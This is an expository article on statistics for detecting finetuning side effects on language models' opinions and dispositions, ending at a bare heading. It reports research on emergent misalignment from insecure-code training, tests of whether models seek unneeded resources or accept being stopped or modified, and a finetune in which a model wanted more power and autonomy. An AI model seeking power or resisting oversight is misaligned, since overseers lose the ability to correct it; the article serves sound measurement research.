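When Miller's paper appeared in 2024, most language model evaluations came without error bars, and developers simply printed the highest score in bold. Miller, who works at Anthropic, proposed treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger set, which makes standard survey statistics applicable. To compare two models, a researcher takes the difference on each question and then averages:

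$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d_i is the finetuned model's average score on question i minus the starting model's, n is the number of questions, and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured shift and the true one. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured shift.

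Pairing helps because some questions draw much higher scores than others. Both models may score near 5 on a question about torture and near 2 on one about taxes, a difference unrelated to the finetune. Subtracting the scores question by question removes it. If the two models' scores vary equally across questions and have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the shift by 1 − ρ. A finetuned model usually still resembles its starting model, so ρ should be high. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50 percent must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant without pairing, according to Wang. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with many answers per question.

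Miller also shows how to plan a test. The minimum detectable shift is the smallest true shift that a test would usually find, where "usually" conventionally means 80 percent of the time:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_S^2/K + \sigma_F^2/K}{n}}$$

The variance ω² describes how much the true shift differs between questions, σ_S² and σ_F² are the sampling variances of the starting and finetuned models' answers, and K is the number of answers per question. The factor 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable shift from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Even an infinite number of answers would lower it only to 6.6, because more answers per question don't reduce ω², so detecting smaller shifts requires more questions.

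These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but six wordings of one question are not. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that standard errors were three times larger when the calculation accounted for the grouping. The usual remedy for paraphrases is to resample whole questions. A computer draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all wordings and answers of each question together, and calculates the mean shift. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the confidence interval.

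An interval covers only the kinds of variation used to calculate it. *Population Fidelity* (2026) repeated its sampling three times to check whether cultural finetuning had brought models' answers, including those on political ideology, closer to a population's. The effect had the same direction in all three sampling runs in 23 of 24 comparisons for one target culture and in 18 of 24 for another. According to the paper, its intervals reflect only repeated sampling.

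Messing found that in applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that included the judge, the prompt and their interactions, so the correct intervals were two to three times as wide. In another test, three language models judged pairs of chatbot answers, each using five versions of the prompt. More data made the problem worse, because conventional intervals shrank around the result for one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 pairs, these 95 percent intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time. The correction is partly too strict for a before-and-after comparison, where a fixed judge's general strictness cancels out, but a researcher needs more than one judge to claim that any reasonable judge would see the shift.

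### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combined most of these methods in a test for two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Self-interest questions ask whether the model would take resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. Oversight questions ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of the two dispositions has 30 questions in six wordings, which makes 180 prompts. Kaplan added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, HarmBench, in one wording each. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts each answer into categories, of which only one counts as aligned, and the score is the percentage of aligned answers. (The main results survived when Kaplan left out replies that took no position.)

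To produce shifts with a known cause, Kaplan finetuned the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent. The questions, dataset size and amount of training stayed the same. Each finetuned model's score is compared with that of the 0 percent finetune, which largely cancels out the effects of finetuning itself. The test detected shifts at 100 percent, where Qwen's score for self-interest fell by 12.1 percentage points (95 percent interval 7.9 to 16.5) with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, and Llama's fell by 30.6 points.

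Varying the training data by known amounts works for opinions too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of two opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 proportions from 0 to 100 percent. On questions outside the training data, the models' answers shifted with the mixture mainly between 30 and 70 percent and then levelled off. Someone who tested only extreme mixtures would miss the levelling off.

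The null test covers the opposite case, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan had every version of each model answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of answers. Across 40 pairs, the self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 pairs for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. Chance alone should produce about 2 in 40, so the intervals are about as wide as they should be, or slightly wider.

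Both sets of answers in a null test come from the same weights, the same questions and normally the same computer, so the test doesn't measure other sources of noise. Kaplan found one of these almost by accident, when the unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest on a later rented server than on the first (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.6 points). A researcher who tested the starting model on one server and the finetuned model later on another could mistake such a difference for a side effect of finetuning.

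Kaplan then split the variance of the difference between paired answers by source. When the judge scored 600 answers again, 98.5 percent received the same label, and across six comparisons its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variance. The models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96 percent, and real differences between questions for up to 25 percent. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve the test far more than using a better judge. These percentages apply to single answers, but each question contributes twelve, from six wordings and two samples. Averaging the twelve reduces the models' randomness but not a difference common to all of them. Differences between questions therefore make up a larger share of the variance in the final average, which is another reason to add questions.

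The small share for the judge doesn't contradict Messing, because Kaplan measured how often one judge gives the same answer a different score, while Messing measured how much judges differ from each other. Kaplan's measurement misses any bias that the judge applies every time. This matters a little here, since the judge belongs to the same Llama family as one of the tested models. Ratings by DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a scale from 1 to 7 largely confirmed the results.

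The precision of the test depends on how the model answers before the finetune:

| Comparison in Kaplan's test | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% harmful against starting model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: 0% harmful against starting model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The numbers are minimum detectable shifts in percentage points. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer to about 95 percent of the self-interest prompts, so its answers vary little and a drop of 3 points is detectable. Llama gives it to about 63 percent, and a yes-or-no score varies most near 50 percent. Detecting a 5-point shift in the less consistent models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. However, a high starting score leaves little room for improvement, so the test can barely detect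 shifts towards more aligned answers. Rare behaviour is even harder to study. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

### When a test finds no shift

Failing to find a shift doesn't show that there is none. To show that any shift is too small to matter, a researcher chooses the smallest shift that would matter and checks whether the 90 percent interval lies entirely within that distance of zero. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) set this limit at 0.3 rating points. Kaplan's paper on dispositions reports an equivalence bound for each null result, which is the smallest limit that the result would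 satisfy.

The bounds distinguish between null results that many papers would report simply as "no significant effect." Finetuning Qwen on 75 percent harmful advice moved self-interest by −1.2 points with reasoning on, and the bound is 2.9. Finetuning Llama on correct advice moved it by −2.2 points, but the interval runs from −8.6 to 4.2, so the bound is 8.6. Only the Qwen result makes a moderate shift unlikely, and its bound leaves out the variation between servers. The bound also applies only to the model as tested, since the same weights shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Kaplan calculated the bounds after the experiments, so they describe the precision of the results and don't count as tests passed.

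### A worked example

Suppose the firm with the HR assistant puts 40 questions to the starting model and the finetuned model, ten each on politics, ethics, AI and existential topics. It scores several answers to each question from 1 to 5 and averages them. The mean paired shift is 0.15, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6 across questions. The standard error is then

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.095$$

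and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.04 to 0.34. Because it includes zero, the firm can't rule out that the finetune had no effect. The minimum detectable shift is 2.8 × 0.095, or about 0.27. If the true shift were exactly 0.15, a test of this size would find it only about 35 percent of the time, and the firm would need about 126 questions to raise that to 80 percent. Nor can the firm tell its managers that the model's opinions stayed the same, since the 90 percent interval reaches 0.31.

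The results for single domains are much less precise. With ten questions and the same standard deviation, the standard error is 0.19 and the minimum detectable shift is about 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The true minimum is somewhat larger, because ten questions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose finetuning shifted only the political answers, by 0.4 points. The average over all 40 questions would move by 0.1, which the overall test would detect less than one time in five. A test on the political questions alone would detect the shift only slightly more than half the time.

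Kaplan saw a similar result in a preliminary run with seven dispositions. The fully harmful finetune's overall score moved by −2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18. Looking at each domain separately is therefore worthwhile, but it creates a new problem.

### Testing many domains

If the firm tests four domains at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, assuming the tests are independent. With twenty domains it is 64 percent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of the four domains needs a p-value of 0.0125 or lower. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true effect. In the firm's example, the correction raises the minimum detectable shift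 per domain from 0.53 to about 0.63.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts instead of the chance of having any. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.60, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so three domains pass, compared with one under Bonferroni. Schreiber and Goldstein ran 23 comparisons of insecure-code and secure-code finetunes and found significant misalignment in seven. After this correction, six remained significant when they compared average scores, and five when they compared the share of badly misaligned answers.

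Choosing the domain with the largest shift also exaggerates the effect, because the largest result is often one that noise increased. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for self-interest and oversight after the preliminary run. Self-interest fell 12 points on the new questions, compared with 18 on the original ones. The firm could likewise use its 40 questions to find a suspicious domain and a new set to test it.

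### Why one training run cannot speak for the recipe

If the firm plans to use exactly the model it tested, it can stop here. The claim that fifty HR answers move a model to the left is more general, however. It concerns a recipe, meaning a dataset together with the training settings, and another seed would have given a different model. If the true shift varies between seeds with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of an estimate from one run is

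$$\text{Var} = \tau^2 + \text{SE}^2$$

More questions and answers reduce SE but don't change τ, and a single run can't be used to estimate τ. Suppose the firm expands its test until the shift is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03. The interval for that one model is 0.24 to 0.36. If the shift varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval for the recipe is −0.10 to 0.70, so the firm still wouldn't know whether another run would produce the shift again.

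In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing ways to finetune models to reason in Greek before they trained one configuration three times with different seeds. Its accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been interpreting. The standard deviation between seeds, τ, was 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek equally consistently. Seed noise evidently depends on what the researcher measures, so these figures don't transfer to opinions.

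Changing the random seed can reverse an effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers and tested it on 175 problems. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost 11 that it could solve before. With a second seed it learned 19 and lost 29, and with a third it learned 18 and lost 24. Three seeds are too few to pool, so the paper reports the spread.

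For behaviour closer to stated values, the evidence is mixed. Fraser and colleagues trained five models per recipe and found that finetuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests fulfilled in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, nearly all with two seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The seeds may still have had similar effects on those three, because similar effects can fall on either side of the 5 percent threshold. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had p-values of 0.051 and below 0.001. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is stronger evidence of seed variation. On a ten-point scale, it became 0.33 points more misaligned with one seed and 0.37 points less misaligned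 with the other. Judging by the reported p-values, sampling alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Those p-values may be somewhat off, since the tests seem to treat three completions of the same prompt as independent and don't pair scores by prompt.

Kaplan's repeated runs agreed more closely. With 100 percent harmful advice, self-interest scores shifted by −12.1 and −12.4 points in the two Qwen runs and by −30.6 and −25.3 in the two Llama runs. Seed variation could not plausibly account for the whole Llama shift, so one or two runs can establish the direction of effects this large. Many of Kaplan's other doses had only one run.

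Political scores may be fairly stable as well. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) finetuned models on summaries of scientific papers using three seeds and found no significant differences between seeds. Without an equivalence bound, this is weak evidence of stability, since three runs could miss a moderate difference.

In the firm's example, five runs with the same spread would narrow the interval for the recipe to about 0.05 to 0.55, which no longer includes zero. To compare the HR data with another dataset, the firm needs several finetuning runs on that dataset too.

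## Side effects of the training content and side effects of any finetuning

A shift may have little to do with the content of the training examples, even if it appears with every training seed. Finetuning on any examples changes a model's weights, and that alone can change its answers. To separate this effect from the effect of the content, researchers train or prompt other models that share only some features of the finetune.

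### What each control rules out

A comparison finetune matches the first finetune in all but the feature under study. The firm could keep its 50 HR questions, rewrite the answers without a political slant, and train a second model with the same settings. The shifts of the two models are then

$$\text{shift}_A = g + c_A, \qquad \text{shift}_B = g + c_B$$

Here g is the effect that any finetune of this size and format would have, c_A is the effect of the slanted content, and c_B is the effect of the neutral content. Subtracting one shift from the other removes both g and the starting model's score, so the firm should compare the two finetuned models directly.

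A significant shift from the starting model in the slanted finetune, but not in the neutral one, does not show that the slant had an effect. Suppose the slanted finetune moves the score by 0.30 and the neutral one by 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first shift is significant. But the difference between them is 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the errors are independent, so the firm has no good evidence that the slant mattered.

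A finetune with the opposite slant is a stronger test because the two contents should move the scores in opposite directions. However, a left-right pair isn't enough to determine the size of g, the effect of any finetuning regardless of content. If one version moves by −0.1 and the other by 0.3, g may be 0.1 with equal and opposite content effects, or zero with unequal content effects. If both versions move the same way, as Terry's two sports-team finetunes mostly did, the likely cause is something they share.

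Finetuning another copy of the model on the same answers, rewritten in a different tone but with their claims unchanged, shows how much of the shift in stated values and opinions depends on style. Without this control, a researcher may attribute an effect of the style to the claims.

A negative-control question is one whose answers should not change if the supposed cause is the true one. For a political finetune, one such question is whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. If the political score of these answers changes too, the judge is probably reacting to style. Stable scores on jigsaws don't show that g is zero, though. A finetune of any slant could make answers blunter on every controversial topic without changing answers about jigsaws, which have no political side.

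The last control is a few-shot baseline. Researchers put some of the training examples in the starting model's prompt and ask it the same questions. This doesn't change the weights, so finetuning can't explain any shift in the answers. If the prompted model answers like the finetuned one, the starting model already associated the examples with the wider views.

### Slanted answers on economics, music and food safety

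Graham and colleagues used all of these controls. They trained 22 versions of GPT-4.1, each on a different dataset. The main datasets pair the same 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, all in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best tax base favours taxing consumption over capital, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. The models trained on these datasets are called Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced.

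For music, 100 questions have answers from either a conservative country music fan or a progressive listener who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. Another 150 questions about musical aesthetics have answers from either a classical music snob or someone open to every genre. For food safety, each of 100 questions has an accurate answer, a pseudoscientific one, and one that keeps the accurate facts but sounds like a wellness magazine.

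A GPT-4.1 judge scored five answers from each model to each of about 500 prompts, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Graham and colleagues define the breadth of a side effect as the range of categories outside the training topic in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Econ-Right moved right in all ten ideological categories, by 0.20 points on average, ranging from 0.13 on cultural taste to 0.32 on criminal justice. Econ-Left moved left in all ten, by 0.19 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.23. Both models also shifted on everyday topics such as food and holiday plans.

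The two models were trained with the same questions, prose style and settings, so the gap of 0.39 must come from the slant of the answers or from chance. With one run per dataset, seed variation could have changed the size of the gap, but it is unlikely to have created it. The left and right versions also moved apart when the economics answers had a friendlier tone, when the questions concerned practical finance, and when the topic was politically coded musical taste. The classical and popular music models fit the pattern less well. For example, the classical snob's model moved slightly to the left on the environment.

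Two tests that don't use a judge support this result. In one, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. Econ-Right chose the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time, Econ-Balanced 60 percent and Econ-Left 84 percent.

The second test used 1,506 OpinionsQA questions and read the probability of each option letter directly. A model's closeness to a group G is

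$$\text{Rep}_G = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} W\big(D_M(q), D_G(q)\big)$$

where D_M(q) and D_G(q) are the model's and the group's distributions of answers to question q, and N is the number of questions. The distance W measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If the model always picks the first of four options and the group always picks the second, W is one third. Graham and colleagues subtracted closeness to Republicans from closeness to Democrats. The result was 0.047 for the starting model, 0.008 for Econ-Right and 0.072 for Econ-Left.

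Econ-Right changed almost entirely by moving closer to Republicans (from 0.662 to 0.703), while its closeness to Democrats stayed at about 0.71. The left and right models were 0.24 apart on a 2020 survey about guns but only 0.01 apart on a survey about race in America. Yet Econ-Right often gave extreme free-text answers about racial groups, so the race survey evidently did not measure all of its change.

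On 46 negative-control prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, the economics models barely moved on the political left-right scale. In a more demanding control, the models chose whether to turn left or right at a fork. Right-trained models chose right a little more often than the starting model, and left-trained models chose it less often. Choices between east and west, in the same format, stayed at about 50 percent, so the shift probably did not come from a general change in how the models handle forced choices.

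For food safety, the same hobby questions failed as a negative control. Graham and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). Training on accurate food advice lowered the score by 0.27, and training on pseudoscience raised it by 0.59. A remark about jigsaws can sound like a laboratory report or a wellness magazine, so the judge may have scored style as belief. The food results therefore show that the models' writing changed broadly, but they are weaker evidence that what the models accept as true changed broadly too.

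### The balanced economics model

Econ-Balanced is the most informative control in the project, and its results differ sharply between tests. Graham and colleagues used two sets of 85 prompts to try to draw out extreme right-wing and left-wing views. Many of these prompts were leading, such as those that stated a bigoted claim as a shared premise or asked for one side of an argument. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and counted the extreme answers.

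| Model | Average shift (right is negative) | Right-wing extremity, leading prompts | Left-wing extremity, leading prompts | Extreme answers, open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Econ-Right | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Econ-Left | +0.19 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Econ-Balanced | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Econ-Right, assistant tone | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
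| Econ-Left, assistant tone | +0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Econ-Balanced, assistant tone | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0% |

On the leading right-wing prompts, Econ-Balanced and Econ-Right both score 0.28, three times as much as the starting model. Econ-Balanced has no right-wing slant, so finetuning can produce this increase without one. Comparing Econ-Right with only the starting model would lead readers to attribute the whole increase to its slant. Econ-Right also scores 0.31 on the left-wing prompts, slightly more than on the right-wing ones, and right-wing training content is a poor explanation for left-wing extremism.

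The two finetuned models no longer tied when Graham and colleagues repeated the right-wing test with five answers per prompt instead of three. On the same scale, the starting model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40, and the 95 percent intervals of the two finetunes didn't overlap. Econ-Balanced's score was 0.15 above the starting model's, and Econ-Right's was 0.26 above it. The slant therefore probably adds to the effect, but more than half of the increase occurs without it.

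Finetuning on other data might not cause that half. The model trained on accurate food-safety answers scored 0.15 in both runs, against 0.09 and 0.14 for the starting model, so its increase was small in the first run and close to zero in the second. Something about the balanced economics data must matter. The academic tone explains only part of the effect, because two balanced models, one with an assistant tone and one with practical finance questions, both scored 0.22. Econ-Balanced also did not become uncritical in general. On 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, it opposed the user as much as the starting model did. Perhaps training on answers that weigh contested economic claims on their merits led the model to treat extreme political claims the same way, but this is a guess.

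The results differed on the open prompts, where Econ-Right gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time and Econ-Balanced gave none in 160 attempts. This is good evidence that the right-leaning content caused the change, because the balanced model had the same questions, academic tone and number of examples. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only eight prompts, and the 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 48 percent. The rate also varied by topic, at 70 percent for Jewish people but zero for gay marriage and for women in leadership. Tone mattered too, as the right-leaning model with an assistant tone gave extreme answers only 2 percent of the time.

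The two tests' results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviour. The leading prompts measure how readily a model builds on an extreme view the user supplied, and finetuning on the balanced data was enough to increase this. The open prompts measure how often a model offers such a view itself, and models did so often only after finetuning on the slanted data.

On the ordinary prompts, Econ-Balanced moved slightly but significantly to the right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average. If finetuning on academic economics causes this shift whatever the political slant of the text, the right-leaning content contributed −0.15 and the left-leaning content +0.24. The two shifts look symmetrical only when measured from the starting model.

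Tone is a likelier explanation for Econ-Balanced's move to the right than the one Graham and colleagues suggest, which is that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1's usual views. The same content in the assistant tone moved the model by only 0.02, and the balanced finance answers moved it by less than 0.01. OpinionsQA, which doesn't use a judge, shows a similar pattern. Econ-Balanced's partisan score fell from 0.047 to 0.034, while its assistant-tone version scored 0.046. Saying the model "moved right" can also mislead, because on economics questions left out of the training data it went from 0.54 to 0.50, the middle of the scale.

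Tone had a much larger effect in the food-safety experiment. The model trained on accurate facts written in a wellness style moved 0.21 to 0.55 towards the credulous end in every category other than the negative controls, while the model trained on plainly written accurate answers moved slightly the other way. The wellness-style model's answers to users with dangerous delusions also became less critical, falling from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 means full opposition. Checking a dataset's factual claims is therefore not enough to predict its side effects.

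### Examples in the prompt instead of training

Graham and colleagues define amplification as the finetuned model's shift minus the starting model's shift when its prompt includes training examples. The prompt contained five question-and-answer pairs and an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples.

On new economics questions, prompting shifted the model nearly as much as finetuning did. Right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted it by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for finetuning, and left-leaning examples by +0.17, compared with +0.24. Outside economics, the left-leaning prompt still shifted the model by about +0.15 on average, roughly three quarters of the shift from finetuning. Because prompting doesn't change the weights, this is good evidence that left-leaning content alone can have a broad effect.

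The right-leaning prompt moved the other ten categories by only −0.01 on average. On criminal justice, it moved the model to the left by 0.07, while the finetune moved it to the right by 0.28. Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting reveals the direction of a finetune's side effects with little compute. That holds for the left-leaning economics data, but the right-leaning prompt did little to predict the finetune's side effects. Prompting with the classical snob examples moved the model to the left, whereas the finetune moved it weakly to the right.

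Part of the amplification may come from the finetuned model seeing more examples. The prompt contained 5 examples, while the finetune used all 200 four times. A prompt with all 200 might have narrowed the gap. Graham and colleagues also tested prompts that presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation or used answers generated by the finetuned model, and the gap stayed about the same.

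They also tried the method on a finetune by Chua and colleagues, who had trained GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious. Averaged over 20 attitudes, such as wanting more autonomy, the finetuned model expressed the attitude in 31.5 percent of answers and the prompted model in 27.4 percent. The differences on some individual attitudes were much larger. The prompted model expressed a wish for more power in 87 percent of answers, compared with 51 percent for the finetuned model. It called recursive self-improvement positive in 50 percent, compared with 94 percent for the finetuned model. A prompt can therefore come close to the average effect of finetuning and still be far off on particular opinions.

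How a prompt presents examples can matter more than the examples themselves. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice and then asked it unrelated questions. Misaligned answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the prompt presented the advice as sample questions and responses to continue than when it presented the same advice as documents to consult. With documents, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned, but adding an instruction to continue the documents' pattern raised the rate to 68 percent for one set of financial examples.

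The gap also varied with the selection of examples, from 11 to 41 points for finance, and several other models showed no gap. A null result from a few-shot baseline may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. Graham and colleagues used a prompt with an explicit instruction to continue, which should allow any effect of the examples to appear. They report that removing the instruction weakens the baseline and makes finetuning look more powerful by comparison.

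### A smaller model and mixed data

On Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, Econ-Left moved left by 0.09 points and Econ-Right moved right by 0.04. Graham and colleagues describe this as a weaker version of the GPT-4.1 result, but the controls support this only for the left-leaning data. Econ-Balanced moved right by 0.06, further than Econ-Right, and the model trained on accurate food-safety advice moved right by 0.03. Judging by these scores, the right-leaning content had no rightward effect of its own.

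The forced-choice test on Gemma gave a different result. The share of left-leaning choices fell by 18 percentage points for Econ-Right and by 6.5 for Econ-Balanced, so the balanced data can't explain about 11 points of the Econ-Right drop. The content effect has the same direction as in GPT-4.1, but whether it appears at all for Econ-Right depends on the test.

Developers often mix general examples into a narrow dataset to limit side effects. Graham and colleagues combined the 200 economics examples with 200 neutral ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The average rightward shift shrank from 0.20 to 0.02, and only two of ten categories still moved significantly. The leftward shift shrank from about 0.20 to 0.10 and remained significant in all ten. Graham and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which the right-leaning data have to overcome.

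Mixing may also hide an effect without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt resembled the training data, the rate was 25 percent. The mixed economics models might answer a general survey much as before but still show the old slant in a conversation that resembles their economics data, so a test of mixing should include such prompts.

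### Eight datasets and the Political Compass

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* seems to contradict the economics experiments. The study finetuned four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families. It used a neutral dataset and a political one for each of four tasks. The neutral datasets contain film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The political ones contain news articles, conversations with US voters, political question-and-answer sessions and summaries of political news.

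The researchers gave the starting and finetuned models the Political Compass with ten prompts and eight combinations of sampling settings, which produced 2,693 usable tests. Finetuning changed between 27 percent (Falcon) and 60 percent (Mistral) of the answers. But the neutral datasets changed the scores about as often as the political ones. Across combinations of model, task and score, the neutral finetunes differed significantly from the starting model in 25 of 30 cases and the political finetunes in 21. The researchers conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference.

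In these models, training on mathematics or film reviews can move a political score, so a shift after political training doesn't establish that the political content caused it. But the conclusion about content doesn't follow, because counting how often scores move ignores the direction. If one dataset moves a model two points to the left and another moves it two points to the right, each counts as one significant shift.

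The paper's direct comparisons of the neutral and political finetunes are evidence against its conclusion. The two finetunes for the same task differed significantly in 25 of 30 cases. Of the answers Llama changed, 72 percent moved to the right after training on general conversations, while 74 percent moved to the left after training on the political conversations. Those political conversations had reduced voters' support for the right, so their content could plausibly have moved Llama's answers to the left. In three of Llama's four tasks, most changed answers moved in one direction after the neutral finetune and in the other direction after the political finetune.

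The study shows that these finetunes had different effects, but not that political content caused the difference. The researchers trained only one model of each kind on almost every dataset, so a difference between two finetunes may come partly from their seeds. The significance tests also treat up to 80 questionnaires from the same model as separate observations, although the sampling settings hardly affected the scores. The datasets in a pair also differ in much besides politics. For example, film reviews and news articles have different lengths, vocabularies and labels, and the study can't determine which difference in the data was responsible.

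Its political datasets also have no common slant. News articles from the left, right and centre might shift a model's opinions in different directions, so the average effect of "political data" could be close to zero even if every article had an effect. Pairs of left and right answers to the same questions avoid this problem.

### Secure code and code for teaching

The best-known comparison finetunes come from Betley, Tan and colleagues, who reported the discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers containing security flaws that the assistant never mentioned. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

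Betley and colleagues then trained a model on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment on any of their tests. The requests, the coding format and the amount of training were therefore not enough to cause misalignment. For their educational control, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model also showed no misalignment in the main tests, so insecure code was not enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

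The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to accept harmful requests. The second model complied with such requests much more often but gave more aligned answers to other questions, so a general loss of refusals is a poor explanation for emergent misalignment. They used ten training seeds for insecure code and six for each control, so the difference doesn't depend on a single training run.

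Later work confirmed the secure control more firmly than the educational one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both datasets with seven seeds each. On standard questions, both models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the prompts resembled the educational training data, the educational model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time on average, while the secure model's rate stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson in which the educational finetune was significantly more misaligned than the starting model, though less so than the insecure one. The paper concludes that the control is a matter of degree. A legitimate reason for the insecure code reduces misalignment but doesn't reliably remove it.

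Even finetuning on secure code, the control, changes a model's answers when the test is sensitive enough. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also gave four model families a moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5, again in the role of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19 percent of the time before finetuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Secure code alone therefore produced more than half of the increase seen with insecure code. On the misalignment test, however, GPT-4o trained on secure code scored slightly better than the original model.

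The effect of finetuning itself also depends on the questionnaire. Finetuning on secure code hardly changed how often GPT-4o gave extreme ratings on the personality questionnaire. Researchers therefore can't measure this effect once and subtract it from every result. They need to measure the comparison finetune's score on every questionnaire they use.

The same experiment shows why researchers have to check the control itself. The Qwen3 model scored 98.8 out of 100 for coherence before finetuning, 51.2 after training on insecure code, and only 45.6 after training on secure code. Secure-code training badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, so it is not a harmless baseline for measuring changes in moral ratings. GPT-4o's secure version still scored 98.4 for coherence, which makes its results easier to interpret.

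### Why the results differ

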